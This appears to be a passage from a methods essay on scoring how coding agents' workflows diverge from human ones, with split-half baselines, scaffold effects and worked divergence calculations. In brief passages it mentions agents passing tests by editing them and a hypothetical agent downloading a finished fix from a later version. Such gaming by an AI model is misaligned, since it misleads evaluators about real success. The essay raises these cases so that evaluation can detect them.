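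*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, a study from the technology company Nebius, covers 143,209 trajectories and uses a split-half control to measure the effect of chance. On 110 tasks that the agents had attempted five times each, the researchers randomly split four of an agent's runs on each task into two halves. They then tested whether the halves differed on six workflow measures: total actions, the share of actions spent exploring the code, edits to the program, test runs, repeated failures, and actions after the last useful one. They did this for 100 random splits, then ran the same test on 60 pairs of different agents with the same scaffold and nearly the same success rate.

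| Workflow measures that differ | Two halves of one agent's runs | Two agents with matched success |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 6 | 30.5% | 100% |
| At least 2 of 6 | 6.4% | 100% |
| At least 3 of 6 | 0.78% | 96.7% |

Comparing an agent with itself would show a difference on at least one of the six measures nearly a third of the time. Most of this comes from testing six measures at once, since six independent tests at the usual 95% level give at least one false alarm 26% of the time. Differences on three or more measures almost never arise by chance.

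The control shows that two agents differ but not by how much, because with enough runs even a trivial difference becomes detectable. To measure the size of the difference, an evaluator should compute the departure score between the two halves and compare the agent's score with that.

The control has to work differently for people, because a person who repeats a task remembers the first attempt, so an evaluator can't collect five fresh runs from each person. The evaluator can instead split the group in half and compare the halves, which gives a human-to-human baseline that includes both chance and individual habits. People who copied from one another have to be in the same half, because otherwise the halves will look more alike than they would if everyone had worked independently.

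### Skill

Agents of different ability can work differently for reasons that have little to do with strategy. *What Resolve Rate Hides* counts search loops, in which an agent searches or reads files at least ten times in a row without editing or testing. These loops occurred in 56.1% of failed runs and 41.1% of successful ones, and in 34.2% of runs on easy tasks and 67.6% on hard ones. An agent that finds the tasks harder will therefore presumably search in loops more often, whatever its approach.

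The split-half study controls for success by pairing agents with similar solve rates. The two agents in each of its 60 pairs differed by at most 1 percentage point in the share of tasks they solved, and typically by 0.4. Because two agents can each solve 60% of the tasks without solving the same ones, a stricter comparison uses only tasks that both agents solve every time. The researchers describe three such tasks for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On one of them, Opus 5 averaged 62.4 actions and 12.4 test runs, while Sol averaged 15.0 and 3.4. Sol made all its edits with short Python programs, and Opus 5 made none that way. These examples show that large differences can remain after strict matching, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

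Matching agents with people is harder. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses data from Kaggle, a site that runs machine-learning competitions and keeps the saved versions of people's code. It includes 4,465 human trajectories, 430 of them from seven competitions that two agents also attempted. One agent was OpenAI's Codex and the other was MLEvolve, which searches through many variants of a solution. Both ran on GPT-5.4 mini.

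Kaggle ranks its competitors, so Yan and colleagues could check whether a difference between agents and people grows or shrinks with human skill. Ensembling, which combines the predictions of several models, made up 6.3% of actions across all the people, 9.8% among those in the top 40%, and 19.7% for Codex. The gap shrinks with skill, but Codex still did about twice as much ensembling as the top 40%, so skill alone does not account for it. The comparison also does not control for time, since the agents had 12 hours and the people had weeks.

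Matching on success fails when an agent solves more tasks than anyone in the human group, because there is nobody to match it with. The evaluator can limit the comparison to tasks that both the agent and some people completed, but these tend to be the easier ones, and the agent's strangest strategies may appear on the tasks left out. Matching can also mislead when the success measure is wrong. An agent that passes tests by editing them would count as equal in skill to one that earned the same score legitimately, so the evaluator has to check how agents succeeded before matching on their scores.

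### Scaffold

*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* also compares the same model under different scaffolds. Some scaffolds supply a dedicated file-editing tool, called a native tool. An agent can also edit a file by running a shell command or a short program. The table gives the share of edits that agents made in two of these ways.

| Model | Scaffold | Native tool | Python program |
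|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 92.4% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | General-purpose | 37.0% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 30.9% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | General-purpose | 0.5% | 69.0% |

Opus 4.7 is the same model in both of its rows, so training doesn't explain the difference between them, though an evaluator who saw only those rows might conclude that it does. GPT-5.5 prefers Python programs under both scaffolds, which is better evidence of a habit of the model.

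The effect of a scaffold also depends on the model, so an evaluator can't measure it once and subtract it. *What Resolve Rate Hides* aligns two runs on the same task and rates how well they agree on which files to work on. When GPT-5.4 ran under OpenCode and Codex, the agreement fell short of the top rating in 93.0% of comparisons. For Claude Opus 4.6 the figure was 18.6%, although its second scaffold was Claude Code instead of Codex. Each agent ran each task only once, so some of this disagreement is due to chance.

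Instructions and settings are part of the scaffold too. Raising Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting tested increased its average number of actions from 31.3 to 54.4, and the share of runs in which it reviewed its changes after its last edit from 12.7% to 66.8%. Yan and colleagues gave Codex a planning prompt of about 1,000 tokens based on the habits of successful people. Of six practices they tracked, three moved towards the human rate and three moved away. For instance, the prompt discouraged a simple way of checking a model on held-out data, and Codex stopped using it altogether, though the best people used it about a quarter of the time. The trained policy was the same throughout, so rewriting the prompt can change its departure score.

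Prompts may matter less than tools for some behaviours. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that some agent behaviours are hard to change through the user's prompt but respond strongly to what the surrounding system provides. Its main example is agents' habits of checking their work.

When comparing agents with people, an evaluator can't hold the scaffold fixed, because people use a screen, a mouse and ordinary software. The evaluator can instead run the agent under several scaffolds and count only the differences from people that appear in all of them. This would miss a strategy that needs a particular tool, but remove most false alarms of the kind in the table.

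### Action vocabularies

To compare workflows, researchers need a shared list of actions, which they can fix in advance and apply by rule. The study from Nebius uses a program that sorts each command into one of ten operations, such as searching, reading, editing or running tests. The program always gives the same command the same label, and it agreed with a panel of six language models on 82.4% of the operations they checked. Agreement was lower, at 68.8%, on its labels for kinds of edits.

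Researchers can also build the list by reading. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) derived 10 actions, such as planning, retrieving and reflecting, and 46 sub-actions from 565 descriptions of agent behaviour in published papers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Two researchers reached 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for sub-actions, and a language model and a researcher reached 0.74 and 0.71. These values are high, but the two researchers labelled 20 sentences from papers, which already described the behaviour in words. Raw trajectories are probably harder to label.

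*Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) instead derives the vocabulary from the trajectories, with the same merging method that developers use to make tokens from text.

1. Record each trajectory as a sequence of basic actions.
2. Find the pair of neighbouring actions that occurs most often across all trajectories, and replace it with a single new unit.
3. Repeat until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

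For example, in the sequence "search, read, edit, test, edit, test, submit", the pair "edit, test" occurs twice. After one merge, the sequence becomes "search, read, edit-test, edit-test, submit". Later merges can join these units into longer procedures. The evaluator doesn't need to think of a procedure in advance, which helps when looking for unfamiliar strategies. However, the method merges only frequent pairs, so if an agent does something strange in one trajectory out of 1,000, the record will show only the ordinary actions it consists of.

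Oderinwale stopped at 192 procedures, the vocabulary size that best grouped each agent's trajectories together. This is sensible for telling agents apart, but a different vocabulary may be best for telling agents from people. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between agents' distributions over procedures was as follows.

| Agents compared | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|
| A model and a smaller one trained on its trajectories | 0.250 |
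| Models of one family from different generations | 0.518 |
| The same model under two scaffolds | 0.533 |

Changing the scaffold moved an agent about as far as changing the model's generation. The last row probably overstates the usual effect, because it seems to rest on Claude 3.5 in two scaffolds, SWE-agent, which lets the model choose its next action, and Agentless, which leads it through a fixed script. Agentless used the same procedure in every run.

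As in Mohanbabu and colleagues' recordings of computer work, the result also depends on the level of detail. Yan and colleagues sorted people's and agents' edits into 10 broad actions and 85 finer ones. On the broad actions, Codex differed from the best people about as much as groups of people at different skill levels differed from each other. The finer actions showed a clear difference between Codex and the best people. Codex spent much of its time adjusting the weights of models it had already combined, while the best people more often added a new model. Codex also rarely reran unchanged code to check a result, which people did at least ten times as often.

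### Language models as judges

An evaluator could skip the vocabulary and ask a language model whether a trajectory looks unusual. Oderinwale tested a version of this with four models from 2024 as judges (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Qwen-2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B). Each judge received a bug report, the correct fix and an agent's response, and had to find the first step where the response went wrong. It then had to classify the error as a wrong file or function name, a wrong operation or order, or a wrong connection between parts. Average agreement between judges (kappa) was between 0.12 and 0.16, and below 0.05 for judges from different model families.

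Kappa can be this low even when the judges often agree. Two judges who each call 80% of trajectories normal would agree 68% of the time if they answered independently (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree 72% of the time, kappa is (0.72 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.125.

Newer models may do better, but the kind of question probably matters more. In the study from Nebius, at least five of six language models agreed on the basic operation in 94.0% of cases. In Yan and colleagues' study, two language models labelled the purpose of an edit and reached a kappa of 0.61. Agreement is therefore good when the model labels one action from a fixed list, and poor when it has to decide what went wrong in a whole response. Oderinwale also asked newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to find trajectories that contained a described sequence of actions. The best scored 0.28, where 1 means no misses and no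 false finds. The correct answers came from Oderinwale's own search program, so some of the errors may be differences in how the program and the models define an action.

A judge that reads whole trajectories is therefore a poor source of departure scores. It could still select trajectories for people to read, as long as the evaluator also checks a sample of the ones it did not select.

### A worked score

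Suppose 20 people repair faulty programs, and an evaluator sorts each repair into one of three procedures: (A) reproducing the fault before fixing it, (B) reading the code and fixing it directly, or (C) rewriting the faulty part from scratch. The evaluator splits the people at random into two groups of ten.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the people | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Second half of the people | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
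| All the people | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| Agent | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two halves is 0.008 bits, which is the human-to-human baseline. To score the agent, the evaluator averages its distribution with that of all the people, which gives (0.275, 0.375, 0.35). The KL divergence from this average is 0.224 bits for the agent and 0.257 bits for the people. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mean of these, 0.24 bits, about 30 times the baseline.

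Chance alone also gives the baseline a minimum that depends on the amount of data. Two samples of n independent repairs from the same distribution over K procedures differ on average by about (K − 1)/(2.77 × n) bits when n is large. With three procedures and 100 repairs in each half, this is 0.007 bits, so the 0.008 could be entirely due to chance. With 192 procedures and 1,000 repairs in each half, it is about 0.07 bits. A finer vocabulary needs much more data, and the evaluator should use similar amounts of data for the agent and the baseline.

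Now suppose the agent sometimes uses a fourth procedure, D, which is to download the finished repair from a later version of the program. Nobody in the human group did this.

| Compared with all the people | Jensen-Shannon divergence (bits) | KL divergence of the agent from people (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with A 0.1, B 0.3, C 0.6 | 0.24 | 1.16 |
| Agent with A 0.1, B 0.3, C 0.5, D 0.1 | 0.25 | infinite |

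The Jensen-Shannon divergence hardly changes when the agent starts using D for a tenth of its repairs. An agent that used D 1% of the time and otherwise worked as people do would score only 0.005 bits, as calculated earlier, which is below the human-to-human baseline. KL divergence is infinite if the agent ever uses D, because no person did. Assuming a small human probability for D makes it finite, but the result then depends on the probability assumed. For the agent in the second row, it is 1.43 bits if that probability is 1 in 1,000 and 2.43 if it is 1 in a million. It is clearer to report the Jensen-Shannon divergence for the overall mix of procedures and, separately, how often the agent used a procedure that no person used.

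Yan and colleagues report a divergence of 0.077 bits between Codex and people over the 10 broad actions. Based on the published shares of each action, about 40% of this comes from housekeeping, which made up 22.9% of people's actions and 7.2% of Codex's, and about a third comes from ensembling. People on Kaggle often tidy their code for others to read, so much of the measured divergence may reflect the audience for the work. When Yan and colleagues added more Codex runs, the divergence fell to 0.041 bits, below the 95% confidence interval they give (0.047 to 0.145). Some of those runs may have used the planning prompt, which would explain part of the drop.

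### Repeating the score for successive models

The Nebius study partly shows how to track models over time, though it has no human reference. Its researchers gave successive versions of Claude Opus the same 110 tasks, scaffold and effort setting. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, the share of file reads that used a command for viewing selected lines rose from 6.9% to 57.7%. Since everything else stayed the same, the change most likely comes from the model. To track a departure score this way, an evaluator needs to hold several things fixed.

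- **Tasks.** Every model has to attempt the same tasks, several times each. Some of the tasks should stay private, because a newer model may have seen public ones, or their solutions, in training.
- **Scaffold.** The tools, prompt, effort setting and time limit should stay the same. If a new model needs a new scaffold, the evaluator should run the old model under it too, to measure how much of the change comes from the scaffold.
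- **Vocabulary.** An induced vocabulary changes if the evaluator derives it again with the new model's trajectories included, so the evaluator should derive it once and keep it.
- **Human reference.** Every model should face the same dated records, with a note of whether the people used AI tools. Yan and colleagues suggest using their fixed human corpus in this way. If the evaluator later collects newer records, the old models need scoring against them too, as with the dated references in Go.
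- **Unseen procedures.** The evaluator should count these separately and keep their descriptions, since a frozen vocabulary will otherwise force new behaviour into old categories.

The count of unseen procedures needs its own human baseline, because any finite group of people leaves out some ordinary methods. The evaluator can get one from the same split by counting how often one half of the people used a procedure that nobody in the other half used. If that happens in 2% of repairs, an agent that uses unseen procedures in 2% of its repairs is no more unusual than a new group of people, but one that does so in 10% is. Even at 2%, someone should read the procedures themselves.
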